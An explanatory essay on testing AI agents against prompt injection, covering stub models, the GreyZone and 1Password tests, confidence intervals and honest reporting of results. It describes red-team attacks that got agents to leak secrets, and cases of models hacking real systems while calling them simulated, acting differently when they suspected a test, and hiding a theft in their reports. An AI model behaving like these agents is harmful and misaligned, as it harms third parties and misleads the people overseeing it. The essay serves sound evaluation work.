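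*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains ten open-source applications that other developers had built, including an email assistant, a trading agent and a banking assistant. The researchers wrote 46 attack scenarios for them, each with a security policy, a goal for the attacker, limits on what the attacker can do and a check of whether the attack broke the policy. GreyZone primarily tests whether automated attack services can find weaknesses in the applications. It supports four such services, but the researchers have reported only two runs, both with Promptfoo.

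In one run, Promptfoo failed to get a secret key from a coding agent in ten messages. The agent refused to reveal the key but agreed to try it on another service, which returned an error. Promptfoo then cited the error as a reason to see the full request, which contained the key, and the agent refused again. If the tool had always reported success, Promptfoo would have had no error to cite.

The attack succeeded in the other run. Promptfoo posed as an ordinary employee and asked an office agent for figures from a confidential memo. The agent refused at first, then accepted without checking a claim that a manager had approved the request. It got the figures from a private agent that the employee couldn't contact and posted them in the group chat. The leak depended on an existing link between the two agents, which a simpler test with one agent and one list of permissions would have left out.

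Two runs are too few to estimate a success rate, and Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat the attacks in a simpler test bed. GreyZone still uses some stubs. The trading agent has a simulated market account and the email assistant has an imitation of Gmail, partly because attacks leave changes that would affect later runs. GreyZone's main advantage is that it keeps the application's own permissions and workflow.

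### When the model suspects a test

A stub model can't tell whether the inbox is fake, but a real model might notice that every supplier has an invented name and that the attacker's address uses a domain reserved for examples. It might then send the bank details because no one could be harmed, which would make the measured attack success rate too high. Or it might guess that the company is testing its security and be unusually careful, which would make the rate too low.

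The best recent evidence comes from tests of hacking ability, so it applies only indirectly to prompt injection. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, while describing those people as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often eight models would do something similar (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

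In a majority of runs, most of the models considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, but the researchers can't tell whether it would do so as often on the real internet.

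Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and considered that the task might be a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2%. Anthropic's newer models tried to do so in 1% of runs or fewer, but they suspected such a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is due to better behaviour and how much to recognising the test.

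The opposite happened in four incidents that Anthropic described in an assessment published in September 2026. Claude models were told that their hacking exercises were simulated and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic first attributed the attacks to the models' stated belief that everything was simulated. It later withdrew that explanation, partly because of experiments that replayed the incidents with altered evidence.

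When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its belief that it was in a simulation may therefore have been more an excuse for carrying on than the reason it did.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but treated its access as permitted. It acted against the target in about 69% of replays. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. A tester who made a fake website look authentic but left out the notice could have measured a rate about three times too high.

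These findings suggest that developers can't safely deal with suspicion by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and in all of those harmful runs it treated at least part of the situation as fake. Discarding them would leave a harm rate of zero, which would be far too low if the model used the simulation as an excuse.

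Changing the evidence and checking whether the behaviour changes is more informative. The office assistant's developers could run the same attacks with obviously invented suppliers and with realistic ones. If the attack success rates differ, how realistic the data is matters for that model. If they are the same, the model may still be reacting to some other clue in both versions.

### Recognising an attack and avoiding it

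A simpler test would show a model the supplier's document and ask whether it contains an attack, but that would measure a different ability. In the UK institute's replays of its July incident, six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where they stated, when asked, that it would harm real people.

1Password, which makes a password manager, found a similar gap with scams. In Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, the company's Jason Meller says every leading model can identify a phishing page (a fake login page) when asked. But when 1Password gave the same models an inbox, a password vault and a routine task, they entered passwords into an attacker's fake page. The company ran eight models through 30 workplace scenarios, three times each. Safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%, and every model made at least one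 critical error in every run. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to forward meeting notes with passwords buried in them, and all eight models forwarded the notes without a warning.

1Password then gave the models a 1,200-word guide to thinking about threats, and critical errors fell from 65 to 2. The guide may also help in real use if a company gives it to its agents. But it also prompts the model to look for threats, so the second set of runs was closer than the first to asking the model whether an email is dangerous.

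The test also uses simulated tools and, according to 1Password's project page, involves no real credentials, emails or systems. The results therefore don't show how often the same agents would give away passwords in a real office, though they do show that a model can pass when acting as a judge and fail when acting as an agent.

### Simulated users

When the assistant asks a question or seeks approval, the outcome depends on the user's reply. For example, the assistant might ask an employee to confirm an email to an unknown address. Testers often have a language model play the employee.

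*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models, answering as simulated participants, reproduced 30 findings from 15 earlier studies of human participants. It scored the match from 0 to 100, and the models' averages were between 50 and 64. Larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-4.1 had the lowest average, more than ten points below the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

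The behaviour scores need particular care because, under the researchers' formula, simulated people who don't react at all to something that influenced real people still score 50. A stronger reaction scores higher, up to a cap, even if it is much stronger than the human one. When the models knew only each person's demographic details, the average behaviour score was 56.

The simulated people were often too cautious. In one of the original studies, people disclosed more when a web page linked to its privacy policy. When the researchers gave the models descriptions of each person's general attitude to privacy, at least 99 of 100 simulated people entered false information with or without the link. In another study, people revealed more sensitive information when they could control which answers would be published, but some simulations showed the reverse.

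The simulated people could also be too alike. With descriptions tailored to the test, 754 of 759 gave the highest answer when asked whether they shred or burn personal documents, and only one mentioned lacking the equipment. With the more general descriptions, 461 gave the highest answer and 125 mentioned practical obstacles, such as not owning a shredder.

None of the 30 findings involved approving an agent's action, so their implications for prompt injection are uncertain. If a simulated employee shows the same caution when approving actions, it will refuse requests that a busy person would approve, and the measured attack success rate will be too low.

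A lack of variety among simulated users could matter even more. Suppose 5% of the company's employees would approve the email to the attacker, and 50 employees encounter the attacker's document in their work. If they decide independently, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will approve it. A simulated employee who gives the same cautious answer in every trial would make the risk look like zero. Li and colleagues suggest using simulated people to identify possible problems, but warn against using them to estimate how large an effect will be.

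### What a real incident proves

Some attack paths exist in products that people already use. Isbarov and colleagues tried 11 attacks on GitHub agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the coding-agent maker Cline, and at least one serious attack succeeded against each provider's agent. They attacked only projects they had created, and told the affected providers about new weaknesses before publishing.

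In an actual incident on February 17, 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Isbarov and colleagues cite Cline's report on the incident as an example of attackers using prompt injection in a GitHub workflow to poison a cache (stored files that later runs reuse) and steal credentials.

An incident like this proves that an injection could get all the way from delivery to an executed action in that version of the product, with those settings. A simulation can't establish this as firmly, because its result applies to the product only if the simulated parts resemble the real ones.

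The incident can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. The one known success could have come from a single attempt or from 10,000. The number of users doesn't help much either. In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's agent, but it couldn't show how many of those agents start automatically when an outsider submits something, or how many had been attacked.

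Failed attempts seldom become public. During the July incident, Mythos 5 also tried prompt injection on other people's coding assistants. The UK institute knows this because it had a full record of the run. Most organisations have no such record of what attackers try against them, so a company with no known incidents can't conclude that its assistant resists attacks.

An incident gives developers a realistic test case. The office assistant's developers could recreate the attack path in a copy of their system, then test it with a stub that always obeys injected instructions to check that their fix blocks the path. If the fix depends on the model refusing, they will need to run the real model repeatedly instead.

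## How to report a result and its limits

The developers have to describe a test's result to people who didn't see it run, such as the manager who decides whether employees can start using the office assistant. The manager will probably want to hear that the product is safe, but a test with a stub model supports much narrower claims. The table lists five common claims and the minimum evidence each one needs.

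| Claim | Least evidence needed | Can a stub supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The harness detects a successful attack | The scorer counts a scripted attack that succeeds, and doesn't count a scripted agent that only does the user's task | Yes |
| The control blocks this action | The control's log shows that it received the call and refused it, and the tool didn't run | Yes, if the control is the real one |
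| This model resists these attacks | Trials with this version of the model in which the planted text arrived in time and the model was able to act, with a count of the actions it proposed | No |
| Other models resist them too | The same full set of attacks, run on each of those models | No |
| The deployed product resists attacks | Trials on a copy of the product with its real permissions and settings, by attackers who can adapt, repeated when the product changes | Only for its fixed controls |

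The claim about the control covers one action, and extending it to every outside address also takes an argument from the control's rule.

### What to include

A reader should be able to work out from the company's report which of these claims the evidence supports. For that, the developers need to state at least:

- which components were stubs, and what each script did
- the versions of the model, harness, control and test suite, and the model's settings
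- how many trials there were, and in how many the planted text reached the model
- in how many trials the model proposed the attacker's action, and in how many the software executed it
- how many runs failed, and whether the success rate includes them
- how many attempts the attacker had at each scenario, and whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios
- what the attacker knew about the model and its defences, and whether the attacker could revise an attack after seeing the response

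For the first item, a report should state whether the stub searches for the planted text, not just that a stub was used, because only a stub that does this search can show that the text arrived.

Shaw's harness saves most of this automatically. For each run, it records the model, the defence, the software versions and a digital fingerprint of the test suite. For each case, it also saves every tool call with its arguments and result, any control that blocked it, and the rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. Other researchers can then apply a different scoring rule without paying for new model runs. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the logs available to them weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

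Shaw also records whether a hijacked agent tells the user. In the one attack that succeeded against the leading model with no defence, the agent carried out the theft and reported only that it had finished the user's task. This is only one case, but a manager who expects employees to notice attacks would want to know it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), also says that evaluators should disclose any relationship with the system's developer. It advises them to keep some things out of public reports, including details of adversarial tests that would help an attacker. The company could publish its counts and a general description of the attacks, and send the exact wording privately to the model's developer.

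### How much a number of trials can show

Suppose the always-obeying stub runs 1,000 times with the same script, and the control blocks the email every time. A statistics program given "0 successes in 1,000 trials" may report that the true rate is at most 0.4%. That figure is meaningless because the calculation requires independent observations, and these runs repeat a single one. The repetitions add no information about any model, though they can show that the harness behaves consistently, for instance that one run doesn't leave changes that affect the next.

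With a real model, separate trials do add information, and a confidence interval shows how much. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Shaw uses the Wilson interval, which still works when no attack succeeds. With no successes in n trials, its upper limit is

z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

Llama 3.1 8B followed none of Shaw's 43 attacks, so the upper limit on its rate of following them is 3.84/46.84, or 8.2%. A model that follows one attack in 50 would produce the same result about 42% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 381 trials without a successful attack, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,838.

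The number of different scenarios matters as well as the number of trials. For 500 trials without a success, the formula gives a limit of 0.8%. But if the company ran 20 scenarios 25 times each, that limit applies only to those 20 scenarios. If repeating a scenario nearly always gives the same result, the company has about 20 observations to generalise from, and the limit for other scenarios of the same kind is 16%.

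NIST's *New Report* summarises AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication that distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider intervals, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. NIST wants evaluators to say which one they are estimating and what they assume.

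NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. It tried this on 22 language models and three general benchmarks, none of which tests prompt injection. The method could still be useful for injection tests, since a company needs to know whether its assistant is slightly vulnerable everywhere or very vulnerable in a few scenarios. The method requires more assumptions than a simple average, but evaluators can check some of them against the data.

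Comparing two defences often takes more trials than testing one. The power of a comparison is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Shaw calculates that detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 60% to 35% with 80% power takes 62 attack scenarios with the defence and 62 without. With the 43 in Shaw's suite, the same formula gives a power of about 65%, so the test would miss a real improvement of that size about a third of the time.

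Many current models have much lower rates, which makes improvements harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% would take about 900 scenarios per condition. When Shaw tested a control that offers the agent only the tools a request needs, the leading model's rate fell from 2.3% to 0%. This was a change from one success in 43 to none, so it does not establish that the control is a complete fix. The intervals, 0.4% to 12.1% and 0% to 8.2%, largely overlap, and Shaw says that calling any of the tested defences the best would be "noise".

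A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If the scorer misses attachments or the attacks are too weak, more trials narrow the interval around the wrong number. A statistically significant difference can still fail the attribution test of Bounite and Iklassov, which checks whether a detail such as the order of the tools could have caused the difference.

### When two success rates are comparable

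Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying quantity, and that people often compare two rates without saying what each one estimates. A comparison is meaningful, they say, when it has both "conceptual coherence", which means that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities, and "measurement validity", which means that each rate measures its quantity accurately. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, a comparison that would be useless however many patients took part.

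To define what is being measured, the evaluator has to specify what counts as a success, which attacker goals the test cases represent, and the attack conditions, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. The evaluator also has to say how several attempts at one goal are combined into a single result.

The number of tries per request can decide which method looks better. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study that compared two methods of getting Llama 2 13B to comply with harmful requests. The new method had a success rate of 89% and the established one 31%. But for each request, the earlier researchers collected 392 responses with the new method and used an automatic scorer to pick the most promising, while they collected only one with the established method. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98%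 of the time. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending unaltered harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best specialised method in a large published comparison had reached 88% on the same model. The scorers weren't identical, so the five-point gap means little. But a new attack that gets many tries should at least have to beat simple repetition.

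The second condition fails when a scorer makes different errors on different systems, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of two equally vulnerable systems with measured rates of 60% and 46%. It also fails when the test cases don't represent real harm. In one published set, ten requests were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the rules. An injection test would have the same fault if the planted text asked the office assistant to do something harmless that the employee might have wanted anyway.

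They recommend that evaluators report the scorer's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) gives similar advice for benchmarks in general. Among other things, it recommends defining the phenomenon, measuring only that and analysing the errors.

The two conditions also help with comparisons between a stub and a real model. In the earlier example, the always-obeying stub had a success rate of 45% and the compliant model 36%. If delivery and the control worked equally well in both runs, the model obeyed the planted text 80% of the time once it had read it (36% divided by 45%). The nine-point gap between the two rates doesn't measure the model's resistance. The comparison is useful when the developers state the assumption that delivery and the control worked equally well, and say what the result estimates.

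### The caveats in the Beam report

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November with Beam, its first open-weight model, states many of its limits next to the results. Reflection tested Beam and ten other models on adapted versions of AgentDojo (949 attack trials per model) and AgentDyn (560). One fixed attack succeeded against Beam in 3.1% of the AgentDojo trials and 3.6% of the AgentDyn trials, and it never succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

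Reflection explains that 0% means no attack succeeded in its trials, and that other attacks or environments might give a different result. Its tables don't include confidence intervals, but the upper Wilson limits for DeepSeek would be about 0.4% and 0.7% in the two suites. The limits for new tasks would probably be higher, because the trials reuse 97 user tasks in one suite and 60 in the other.

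Reflection ran all the models in its own harness, so it warns readers not to compare the rates directly with public AgentDojo and AgentDyn scores. Nemotron 3 Ultra had an attack success rate of only 1.2% on the AgentDojo version, lower than Beam's, but it completed just 61% of the ordinary tasks there and 22% on the other suite. Reflection explains in a note that the low rate "partly reflects not acting at all". The note is attached to the model's name in the table, so anyone who copies the table is likely to copy the warning too.

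The company then added a short policy to the developer's instructions, telling the agent to ignore instructions in tool results. Beam's attack success rates fell to 0.3% and 0%. Its completion rate for ordinary tasks on the AgentDyn version rose by 1.7 percentage points, which Reflection points out is a difference of about one task.

The most important caveat is that the attack was fixed. Reflection also commissioned tests from Gray Swan, whose automated attacker could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Reflection reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In a group of tests that included prompt injection, attempts rarely succeeded, but repeated attempts could produce a successful attack in most scenarios.

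A fair summary of how well Beam resists injections includes both results, because a reader who saw only the 0% would get a very different impression. The two results are compatible, since the attacker, the number of attempts and the harness all differed. Reflection also warns that the attacker had trained against Claude models, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

### What the official guidance covers

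NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft contains preliminary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and for analysing and reporting the results. The news site Executive Gov reported that NIST wants evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims and avoid overgeneralising.

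This advice applies well to an injection test with a fixed set of cases, but NIST didn't write it mainly for security. NIST wrote in the draft that the guidance focuses on measuring capabilities, although many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. Researchers at Princeton quoted this statement in their comments on the draft and urged NIST to expand the scope.

The international network of government AI institutes published its own guide in July (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide excludes adversarial testing, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, all of which matter for prompt injection. It says many of its practices also apply to agents, but refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for problems such as the design of the surrounding software.

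ISED's advice is broader and fits injection tests better. ISED asks evaluators to state the test's purpose, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty, and whether a result describes a single trial or someone trying hundreds of variations. None of this deals specifically with stubs, so a company could follow it and still leave readers unsure whether a real model was used. The developers need to add that information, along with the delivery count and the split between proposed and executed actions.

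### Putting the limit in the headline

Suppose the company's website says, "The assistant passed 500 injection tests." If the developers used an always-obeying stub, an accurate version would be:

> In 500 test runs, a script standing in for the AI model tried to email bank details outside the company, and our email control blocked every attempt. We did not test a real AI model.

If the script sent the same email each time, even "500" is misleading. The company should say that the control blocked the one forbidden email that was tested.

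Now suppose the developers used a real model on 500 different scenarios, once each. Ten runs ended in server errors, and in 40 others the assistant never opened the document with the planted text. In the remaining 450, the model proposed the forbidden email nine times and the control blocked it each time. The company could write:

> Our AI model read fixed malicious instructions in 450 tests and tried to email bank details outside the company in nine. Our email control blocked all nine attempts.

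The original sentence included as passes 50 runs in which the model never read the attack. It also left out the nine times the model obeyed the attack. The model's rate of obeying is 2%, with an interval of 1.1% to 3.8% for similar scenarios and attacks.

The nine blocked emails are weak statistical evidence about the control, because zero failures in nine trials only puts an upper limit of 30% on its failure rate. The full report should therefore support its claim about the control with the control's rule and the stub tests, and its claim about the model with the 450 trials.

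The sentence that reports a result has to include its main limit, because an insurer may see only that sentence from a company's report. Many readers probably ignore long lists of limits, and those who make decisions may be the least likely to study a technical appendix. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that test results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to acknowledge readers without technical training.

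One sentence can't include every limit, so the developers should choose the limit most likely to change the reader's decision. For a stub run, that is the absence of a real model. For a test with a real model, it will often be that the attacks were fixed or that the attacker had only one attempt. Anyone who wants to check the result or run the test again still needs the full list of limits.

A company that reports its test's limits may look worse than a competitor that advertises only its 500 passes. NIST has acknowledged that some results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting", and buyers have little reason to expect this to stop on its own. Buyers can ask both companies whether a real model took part, how often it read the planted text, how often it proposed the attacker's action, and how often the software carried that action out.
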